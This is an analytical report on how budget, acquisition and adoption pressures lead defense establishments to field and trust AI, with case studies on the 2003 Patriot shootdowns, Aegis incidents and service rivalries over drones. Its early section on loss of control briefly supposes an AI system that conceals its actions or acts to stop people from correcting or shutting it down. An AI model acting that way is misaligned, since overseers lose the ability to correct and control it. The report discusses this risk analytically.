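# Bureaucratic pressures inside defense establishments to field and trust AI

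## How military AI reaches the field, and why organizations might rush it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, predict engine failures, draft staff papers, suggest targets and, in some weapons, choose and strike them. The best-documented user is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its best-known AI program, Project Maven, started in 2017 as a team teaching software to recognize objects in surveillance footage. By February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI-related investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

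Fielding a system means giving it to operational units for real use. The officials who make that decision work in organizations that compete for budgets, reward fast delivery and sometimes set adoption targets, which are numbers, deadlines or usage measures by which superiors judge an organization's uptake of AI. This report examines the claim that these pressures lead defense establishments to field AI, and to rely on it, before anyone knows how it fails. The bolder part of the claim is that this creates a risk, missing from the usual warnings, of losing control of AI.

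Those warnings mostly concern the companies that build AI. In them, the danger comes from how a company trains a model and what the model comes to pursue, and the company is responsible for the remedy. The claim about bureaucracies is compatible with this view, because even if a company did everything right, an army could still give its model a job that nobody had tested it for.

*Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) offers some reasons to expect armies to rush AI into use. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point but writes for himself, is answering the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and change is expensive, though they treat the military as an exception that needs its own analysis. A doctor who trusts an unproven tool can be sued for malpractice, but when a military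 project fails, Sullivan argues, the loss falls on taxpayers or on civilians near the target, and classification keeps outsiders from learning how often this happens. Fear that an enemy will field AI first also encourages armies to move early.

The argument that defense organizations might rush AI rests on incentives, but the Pentagon also has strong incentives to go slowly. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a paper from about 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, opens with two Ukrainian volunteers who wrote software to spot camouflaged targets and got it to soldiers within weeks. Pentagon software, with or without AI, routinely takes years.

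### Two ways to lose control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot understand, correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm, whether or not the system has aims of its own.

Even when an AI system isn't working against its users, they sometimes run out of time, information or alternatives. An air-defense crew may have only a few seconds to overrule a wrong identification, or a headquarters may have handed so much of its work to a program that its staff can no longer do that work without it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse.

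In the other situation, a system resists correction by concealing what it is doing or acting to stop people from changing it or shutting it down. Misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend, is usually the suspected cause. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require the department to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Either situation would breach that standard.

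It matters whether a piece of evidence concerns operators who can't correct a system in time or a system that resists correction. Haste can plausibly cause the first problem, since thin training, a confusing screen or a skipped test is enough. The second takes more steps, because the system has to be misaligned and the hurry has to let that go unnoticed. Congress has at least asked the Pentagon to think about much more capable machines. The Institute for Law & AI describes a law that requires a steering committee on advanced AI, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense, to report by January 31, 2027.

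### The path to fielding

On paper, a US system passes six points before it reaches a unit, and someone can stop it at each one. The incentives of those people are largely inferred from their responsibilities. The 2025 overhaul of Pentagon buying changed several of the steps, but the traditional order is still the best guide to the process.

Fielding military AI begins with a requirement, a formal statement of need. It is usually written by a service, a branch of the armed forces such as the Army, Navy or Air Force, with its own budget and promotion system. The service's headquarters staff can let the requirement lapse. An officer who does that protects money and posts for the ships or aircraft the service already has. The harm comes later, if a rival service or an enemy gets the capability first. Formal requirements also suit AI badly. CSIS observed that good AI tools come from repeated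 revision with their users. A document written at the start can't list everything those users will turn out to need.

The project then needs funding. Service budget staff, the defense secretary's staff and the appropriations committees in Congress can each cut it to free money for projects with more vocal supporters. A young AI project is easy to cut because few jobs or careers depend on it yet, whereas a program of record, which has its own approved requirement and a lasting line in the budget, has defenders. Different organizations typically pay for developing a system and for running it afterwards, and CSIS warned that even a tool its users love will probably struggle for a place in the budget once the development money ends. That struggle delays projects, but it can also give a manager a reason to hurry, because getting the tool to users early creates demand the manager can point to when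 seeking a budget line.

Only the contracting officer can bind the government to a deal, so this is the person to convince at the contract stage. The officer gains little by moving quickly, and a mistake can be serious because a losing bidder may protest to GAO and delay the award for up to 100 days.

A program's own engineers test whether the system meets its specification. Operational testing then puts it under realistic conditions with the troops who will use it, before full fielding. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the independent test office) oversees this for the programs on its list and reports to Congress. By law, a major program can't go into full production until operational testing is complete. Testers who find a fault early protect the troops, but it is hard to get credit for preventing an accident. The delay, however, is immediately visible to the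 program manager, who will probably hold the job for only a few years. Many programs also fall outside the office's oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported from a GAO audit that as of February 2026, after the Pentagon had cut the office's staff in 2025, the list included just 15 of about 110 active efforts on one fast-track buying route.

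Some of the pressure on testing comes from the technology itself rather than from ambition or politics. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that a model in the field benefits from retraining on fresh data from the theater, but even small changes to the data can shift its behavior in ways that are hard to trace, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose running the reviews alongside development, with military legal and operational advisers working inside the companies, to find defects before engineers build on them.

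The next step is security authorization. Before software may run on a military network, an official must sign for it and accept the risk of a breach. If hackers then get in, there is a record of who approved the software, whereas refusing leaves the network no less safe and delays only someone else's project. Officials therefore have a strong incentive to delay. AI projects must repeat this step often, since a model that needs constant retraining also needs constant redeployment.

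Finally, the tool reaches a commander, who can choose not to use it, as some do. Using it pleases superiors who want to see new technology in use, especially if there is an adoption target. But if the tool contributes to killing the wrong people, the commander is accountable for the order.

The Chief Digital and AI Office has been responsible since 2022 for spreading data and AI tools through the department, and it also oversees whether the department uses AI responsibly. Its officials told GAO that its Responsible AI Division was meant to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment and testing, while also streamlining policy barriers. There is a decent case for combining these roles, because soldiers won't use what they don't trust. But when a test result would delay a rollout, the office has a stake in both the testing and the rollout. The office reported directly to the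 deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when a memo moved it down a level, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The memo presented the change as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). GAO found that problems with staffing and with collaboration across the department hurt the office's work on responsible AI.

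So the process as a whole doesn't consistently favor haste or delay. Officials who would be blamed for approving a system that fails, such as the contracting officer and the network authorizer, have reason to stall. We should expect haste where officials get immediate credit for an approval and someone else bears the consequences of a failure, or where an urgent-need purchase or a commercial software license bypasses the slow officials altogether.

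### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons face an extra check under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. At the second review, they must verify, among other things, that testing covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that trained operators have clear procedures for switching the system off, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended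 behavior.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Whoever decides what is appropriate therefore has wide discretion. The directive also specifies that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the standard.

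Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised defenses that shoot down incoming attacks on bases, ships or vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed drones or anything that isn't a weapon system, and that last category seems to include much of the AI that analysts and planners use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) objects to this distinction between weapon systems and other software. It argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is now so much a part of the weapon that the department should regulate it as one.

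It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Before the 2023 rewrite, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed to FedScoop in *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Perhaps nobody had a weapon that needed it. Perhaps needing three senior signatures deterred program managers, in which case bureaucracy slowed AI down. The definitions may also have let them avoid the review. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to act autonomously reach units as semi-autonomous ones through policy alone.

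The directive's status in late 2026 is uncertain. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risk if a quick rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. Congress had also begun drafting its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate bill was detailed, while a House version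 mostly directed the Pentagon to update its policy, and final passage was uncertain.

The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. Almost three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review in the present tense, and no public report of a reissued directive had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without publishing it. The 2023 version is the latest public one.

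### What the study of organizations predicts

These pressures also affect decisions that don't involve AI. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government's apparent choice is often the result of bargaining among officials who each fight for their own office, an idea called bureaucratic politics. In October 1962, for example, the Air Force and the CIA delayed the spy flight that would find the Soviet missiles in Cuba while they argued over whose pilots would fly the plane.

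A second problem with adoption targets is that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to move it, as the British economist Charles Goodhart and the American psychologist Donald Campbell each observed in the 1970s. American commanders in Vietnam, whose superiors graded them on enemy dead, had a reason to count dead civilians as enemy, and some did. The stakes are far lower in counting soldiers who logged in to a chatbot, but that count can also rise without anyone being better at their job.

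After years of studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance." People at NASA saw hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets on flight after flight, and because each shuttle returned safely, they gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan found very little deliberate rule-breaking, so looking for a culprit wouldn't have helped.

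Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from the design of the whole system. Where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and trouble spreads faster than people can step in (tight coupling), serious failures will occasionally happen however careful the staff are. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light led operators to cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the idea to nuclear weapons and found a record of near misses that favored Perrow over a more optimistic school, which expected training and backup systems to keep things safe. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned that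 alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed interceptors, which an officer stopped on the runway.

Older research suggests that armed forces are more likely to resist innovation than to rush it. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) looked at Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and concluded that armed forces seldom innovate unless defeat or civilian leaders make them. In Britain, politicians had to press an air force devoted to bombers to build up fighter defenses it did not much want. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), agreed that military organizations resist change but thought civilian orders mattered less than senior officers who opened a path to promotion for younger ones with new skills. The US Navy did this for its aviators, but the process can take a generation.

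Theory therefore predicts both haste and delay, depending on who wants the system and who bears the consequences if it fails. It predicts that a service will delay AI that threatens its pilots or tanks, and hurry AI that wins it money from a rival. Posen thought a military needed outside pressure to get moving, from civilian leaders with a deadline. People who worry about premature fielding fear that same pressure.

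### The cases

Nine cases test these expectations. The first two are the Patriot air-defense batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and the services' long rivalry over drones and command networks. The third is Replicator, the Pentagon's two-year drive for thousands of attritable drones, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The next four are Israel's AI-assisted production of targets in Gaza, the 2025 overhaul of Pentagon buying and testing, the January 2026 AI strategy, and the use of Maven against Iran in 2026. The eighth is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, included because the company makes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and tried to limit their military use. The last is a set of experiments and surveys on how far soldiers and officials trust AI, which can show distrust as easily as trust.

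The selection favors episodes in which outsiders can see both the pressure on officials and what anyone knew at the time about how the system failed. This tends to overrepresent disasters, because they produce inquiries, while rushed systems that work and good systems that are cancelled during budgeting leave few records. Nine cases picked this way can show that a mechanism operates, but not how often.

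Most of the examples in this section are American because most of the public record is. Congressional auditors, the independent test office, senators' letters and a persistent trade press give outsiders a view of the Pentagon that they don't have of the Chinese or Russian defense ministries. Much of what outsiders know about Israel's systems comes from journalists' interviews. Even the American record has gaps. Reporters spent months in 2023 asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out reviews under the new Directive 3000.09, and DefenseScoop's resulting story was headlined *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

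## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system, made by Raytheon, that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets and killed all three men aboard. Unlike most current AI, the Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers and didn't learn from data. The shootdowns are still a useful case of misplaced trust because American and British investigators recorded much of what the crews saw, and the Army had known about some of the faults for years.

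### What automatic mode left to the crew

When a Patriot radar detects an object, the software gives it an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. Operators see the result as a symbol, called a track, on a screen. The software bases the identity on the object's location, speed and electronic emissions, and on an identification friend or foe (IFF) check. In this check, the battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder on any friendly aircraft should answer with a code.

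In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software ranks threats and a person has to authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement once it had begun. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, started working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly planes fly and mistakes are much easier to make. Hawley's early studies suggested that the rules were too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

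That caution gave way in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Batteries were reacting to false targets by January 18, two days before the first real missile attack in the theater, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Soldiers at first had no part in the decision to fire, but units later changed to a manual mode that gave it back to them. By 2002, however, the Army's official guidance made automatic the default again, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The study treats this as a choice by the organization, since the equipment allowed either approach.

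### The Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the pilot began his descent, the jet's flight profile met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a Patriot crew saw the symbol for one heading straight for them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

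The crew ran an IFF query on the track and got no answer, for two unrelated reasons. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The crew could also send an encrypted query, called Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through another battery's radio and had little information about other aircraft in the area. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed.

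The British board faulted the classification criteria for covering the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide rather than the known threat in Iraq. It also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. Factors unrelated to the battery also contributed. The planners of the return routes hadn't allowed for where the Patriots were, and aircrew had misleading instructions about flying without IFF. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew. It concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

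### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On April 2, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he had named American Patriots as one of his main concerns. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the air defense command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and decided that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident," according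 to the Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. If that happened here, the matching reports were worth very little, because the batteries were confirming an error they had produced together.

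The published accounts disagree about the order to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge, the tactical director, said "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor carried its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's jet. If Hawley is right, the precaution introduced after the first deaths failed because an order to ready the launchers was in practice an order to fire.

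### Two engagements in eleven

The two jets were among the 11 targets Patriot engaged in the war, or 18 percent. The other nine were Iraqi missiles. Ding puts the figure at 25 percent, three out of 12, because he counts a March 25 incident in which no Patriot fired. A Patriot radar had locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without hurting anyone.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down an aircraft in only about one of every 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, used the same sortie count to explain why trusting the software was dangerous. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms in the war, against nine real ones, so any given alarm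 would have had about an even chance of being real.

Automatic mode also had benefits. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none caused damage or deaths. The board called the missile defense a substantial success. A rule requiring crews to take their time examining every track would have protected White and the Tornado's crew, but it might well have let a missile reach troops on the ground.

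### Why the faults stayed in service

The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly. The Defense Science Board wrote that this was no surprise, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, and its members were "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Testers had also found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody corrected that problem or added it to operator training, according to a passage Ding quotes from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy.

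Hawley blames the way the Pentagon buys equipment. Program offices mostly track schedule and funding, and most serious testing comes just before a formal review, when development is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. He told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had "already spent all this money on it, and so they fielded it." The clearest evidence in this case that the Army fielded a system despite known flaws comes from the General Accounting Office, which had found that in earlier rounds of Patriot development the Army thought it necessary to go ahead with production although tests had revealed major problems.

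The other cause was Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came home "very full of itself," in Hawley's words, and then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. The Army's board of inquiry later criticized that training for its "rote drills." The confidence was odd, because a timing error in Patriot's software had kept a battery from intercepting the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding reports that specialists already knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

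In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research about people and automation implied for air defense, and he urged the Army's system and training developers, without success, to be careful with automatic mode. After the 2003 deaths, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious interest in this version of events, and Ding relies on him heavily, so their accounts are not independent. But the British board and the Defense Science Board each found, without relying on Hawley's recollections, that the Army had trained operators to trust the system.

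Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Charles Perrow's sense. That fits the false missile track over Karbala fairly well. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, as Ding argues, because both Patriot operators and pilots already knew about the weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft. Diane Vaughan's account of NASA seems to fit the Tornado case better, because the Army had seen IFF fail in repeated exercises without losing an aircraft as a result, and had become used to carrying on despite the failures.

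Schedule and budget pressure during Patriot's development left faults in place, success then led people to trust the system more than the evidence justified, and the Army didn't act on warnings. Patriot had been in service for 19 years, and it wasn't rushed to Iraq before anyone learned how it failed. Ding puts much of the blame on a procurement process that was too rigid and brought in operators too late. He contrasts it with Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works with its users from the start. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit's flight-planning tool began to fail under the load, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single mission and that a mistake in it would have done less harm. Still, the example suggests that getting software to users early can be safer than waiting, provided that the developers can still change it.

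### What changed afterwards

The technical failures were the Tornado's transponder, the unreliable Mode 4 equipment and the false missile track. According to the Ministry of Defence, a working transponder alone would have saved the Tornado. But transponders sometimes fail in war, and the Army had chosen criteria that counted an aircraft's failure to respond as evidence that it was a missile. The missing codes, the isolated battery, the training and the ambiguous order about launchers were organizational failures, most of which the Army could have fixed without new technology.

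The quickest response came from the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations. After White's death, it took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so this in effect took Patriot out of the war. Hawley thinks it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them, and if it had, distrust of the system could also have led to deaths.

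The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the links between air defense systems and giving operators more control. The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to hardware, software and tactics, including satellite radio links for battalion command posts. British commanders recommended an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and begun teaching trainees to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred when tests of software upgrades departed from the script.

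Nobody seems to have been held accountable for the earlier decisions. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unfair, while a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Ding observes that military officers usually staff these inquiries and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. That weakens the incentive to fix faults during development, when doing so is cheapest.

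### The Navy's Aegis

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for the Patriot battery itself was more operator control. The US Navy already ran a similar system that way: Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, which also tracks threats and can fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compared the two mode by mode and found that they had similar capabilities. Aegis crews can separately turn on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and automatic removal of false tracks, whereas Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

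The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. In the same manual, the Navy told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct IFF reply, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

More human control did not prevent a worse disaster on July 3, 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and the crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The crew would have done better to trust Aegis, which correctly showed the plane climbing. They instead reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter.

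The system's design also contributed to the crew's error. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings and work out the change themselves during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, told Ding that he had ended up screaming at his boss over the missing indicator. He said the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Another possible cause is that Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number without alerting anyone, so a sailor who looked up the old number got data on a Navy plane landing far away.

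More than two decades after the Tornado was shot down, identifying friendly aircraft still depended on equipment that could fail without the crew knowing. On December 22, 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down, and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected safely. Navy investigators found that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on watch didn't know it was down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. The Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too and has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

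### From fixed rules to general-purpose models

Patriot crews lost control because they couldn't correct the system in time. The case shows that keeping a person at the controls may add very little protection, as laboratory studies of automation bias also suggest. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The case isn't evidence about misalignment, because the software had no aims of its own and couldn't have hidden anything from the crews.

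The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. Investigators couldn't do the same with a large language model, a general-purpose system that learns from enormous amounts of text, because it has no comparable list of criteria to inspect. Its developer may also replace it within months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that Patriot was a mature, narrow system with decades of testing, while the models now entering military use are neither mature nor narrow. They infer that the danger is greater today.

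That is plausible where a model helps to choose targets at speed. It is much less obvious for most office work, because an officer checking a summary usually has more than a minute and can read the original. The stronger reason for concern is that an organization may not act on what it knows. The Army's testers had found a specific, repeatable error, and the crews still went to war without training on it. With a general-purpose model, testers would have to find errors across many more tasks.

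## Rivalry between the services over drones and command networks

A single service, the Army, bought Patriot, trained its crews and decided how far to trust it. Much of the AI now entering use draws on data from several services, which compete for money and missions. That competition can lead a service to resist a technology or to rush it into use. Drones and command networks provide good evidence that rivalry makes services resist technology, but much weaker evidence that it makes them rush.

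### The Air Force and the Predator

The Predator is a drone that can watch one place for most of a day while its crew sits on the ground. Robert Gates wanted something like it in 1992, when he ran the CIA, but the Air Force would not share the cost of an aircraft without a pilot, he recalled in an April 2008 speech to Air Force officers. By then he was defense secretary, and troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were asking for far more drone surveillance than they were getting. He told the officers that persuading the services to send more had been "like pulling teeth." He set up a task force to get drones to the troops faster, and by 2011 the Air Force had more than doubled the number of drone patrols it kept in the air around the clock.

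Air Force leaders seem to have cared more about keeping drones away from the Army than about flying large numbers of them. In the 1990s the Air Force secured the job of operating the Predator, which the Army also wanted, and in 2007 it asked to manage every service's medium- and high-altitude drones. The other services objected, and the deputy secretary of defense refused the request.

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald try to explain such behavior in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), a history of American unmanned weapons from naval mines to the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. They argue that service identity, a service's settled idea of what it is for, influenced which weapons got money more than any comparison of capabilities did. At the book's Hoover Institution launch, Schneider said that the Air Force had adopted unmanned systems more readily than the other services,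 but in ways that upheld its core idea of strategic air power. In a review for an Air Force journal, Wes Hutto describes the motive they identify as insecurity. The Air Force took on drone missions against al-Qaeda partly because it worried about its standing as an independent service, and it bought aircraft that could also serve its traditional campaigns.

In an earlier chapter on defense budgets, Schneider wrote that an unmanned system was more likely to fail if it threatened a service's identity, and more likely to stagnate if nobody inside the service championed it. Only a war, Congress or an influential outsider changed that. Joint programs almost never kept enough support within the services to last more than a few budget years.

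In his review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Carl Rhodes wanted more on wartime demand, because the Predator was not especially advanced but could stay overhead longer than crewed aircraft. Robert Coventry, in a 2026 review, objects that Schneider and Macdonald say almost nothing about the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. This omission matters because an agency with no fighter pilots to protect would be a good test of whether identity matters. But demand alone can't explain the Air Force's slowness, since troops were already asking for more drones in 2008 and Gates still had to push the service.

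Pilots also had career reasons to avoid drones. GAO reported in 2014 that drone pilots had been promoted at below-average rates at 20 of the 24 Air Force promotion boards since 2006. The Air Force said this was because commanders had often sent their less competitive pilots to drone squadrons, which suggests that commanders valued drone work less than other flying. Stephen Rosen's theory of innovation predicts that new skills spread only when officers can build careers on them. By 2019, GAO found that drone pilots' promotion rates had risen and were generally similar to those of other pilots, but this was more than a decade after the wars had made drones essential.

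The same attitudes slowed automation in the Air Force, which in this case probably trusted it too little. A commentary in War on the Rocks noted that a pilot had always held the Air Force's top post, and that the service had worked hard to rename unmanned aircraft "remotely piloted." Air Force officials admitted informally that they gave low priority to letting one person control several drones at once. The Army, which had fewer pilots' careers to protect in this field, let enlisted soldiers operate a close relative of the Predator and let software land it. Air Force pilots landed their Predators by hand and crashed a fair number.

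### The carrier drone that became a tanker

The Navy's case is harder to interpret. In July 2013 an experimental Northrop Grumman jet, the X-47B, landed itself on an aircraft carrier, which is among the hardest things a pilot does. The Navy planned to follow it with UCLASS (Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike), a drone that would watch large areas of sea and carry some weapons. Several members of Congress wanted a stealthy long-range bomber instead, and the argument over requirements lasted for years. In its February 2016 budget, the Pentagon redirected the program to build a refueling drone, later named the MQ-25, and Boeing won the contract in 2018.

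Service identity could explain why the Navy chose an unmanned tanker over an unmanned bomber. A tanker extends the range of Navy fighters and takes no pilot's job, while a bomber would compete with them directly. But the Navy also needed tankers, because its fighters were spending perhaps a quarter of their sorties refueling other fighters, which wore out the aircraft. Refueling was also arguably a sensible first job for an autonomous carrier aircraft, since a mistake would endanger fewer people than a mistake with a bomb. Even if the Navy was protecting its pilots, it may have ended up with the more cautious way to introduce the technology.

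### Three networks under one label

A command network carries data between sensors, commanders and weapons. In many American operations centers, analysts read from several screens and retype what they find into another system, a method the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" analysis. Since 2019 the Pentagon has wanted to connect the data, an effort now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. AI is one of the main reasons, because a program can't search data held in separate systems.

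Each service has its own effort under that label. The Army has Project Convergence, a series of large field experiments; the Navy has Project Overmatch; and the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), GAO's latest full audit of the joint effort, found that military organizations were pursuing such projects "largely in isolation." The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for fiscal 2025 but had no framework for deciding which investments served the joint goal and no way to track progress toward it. GAO listed separate data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Several commands could not explain how their own systems contributed to the joint goal.

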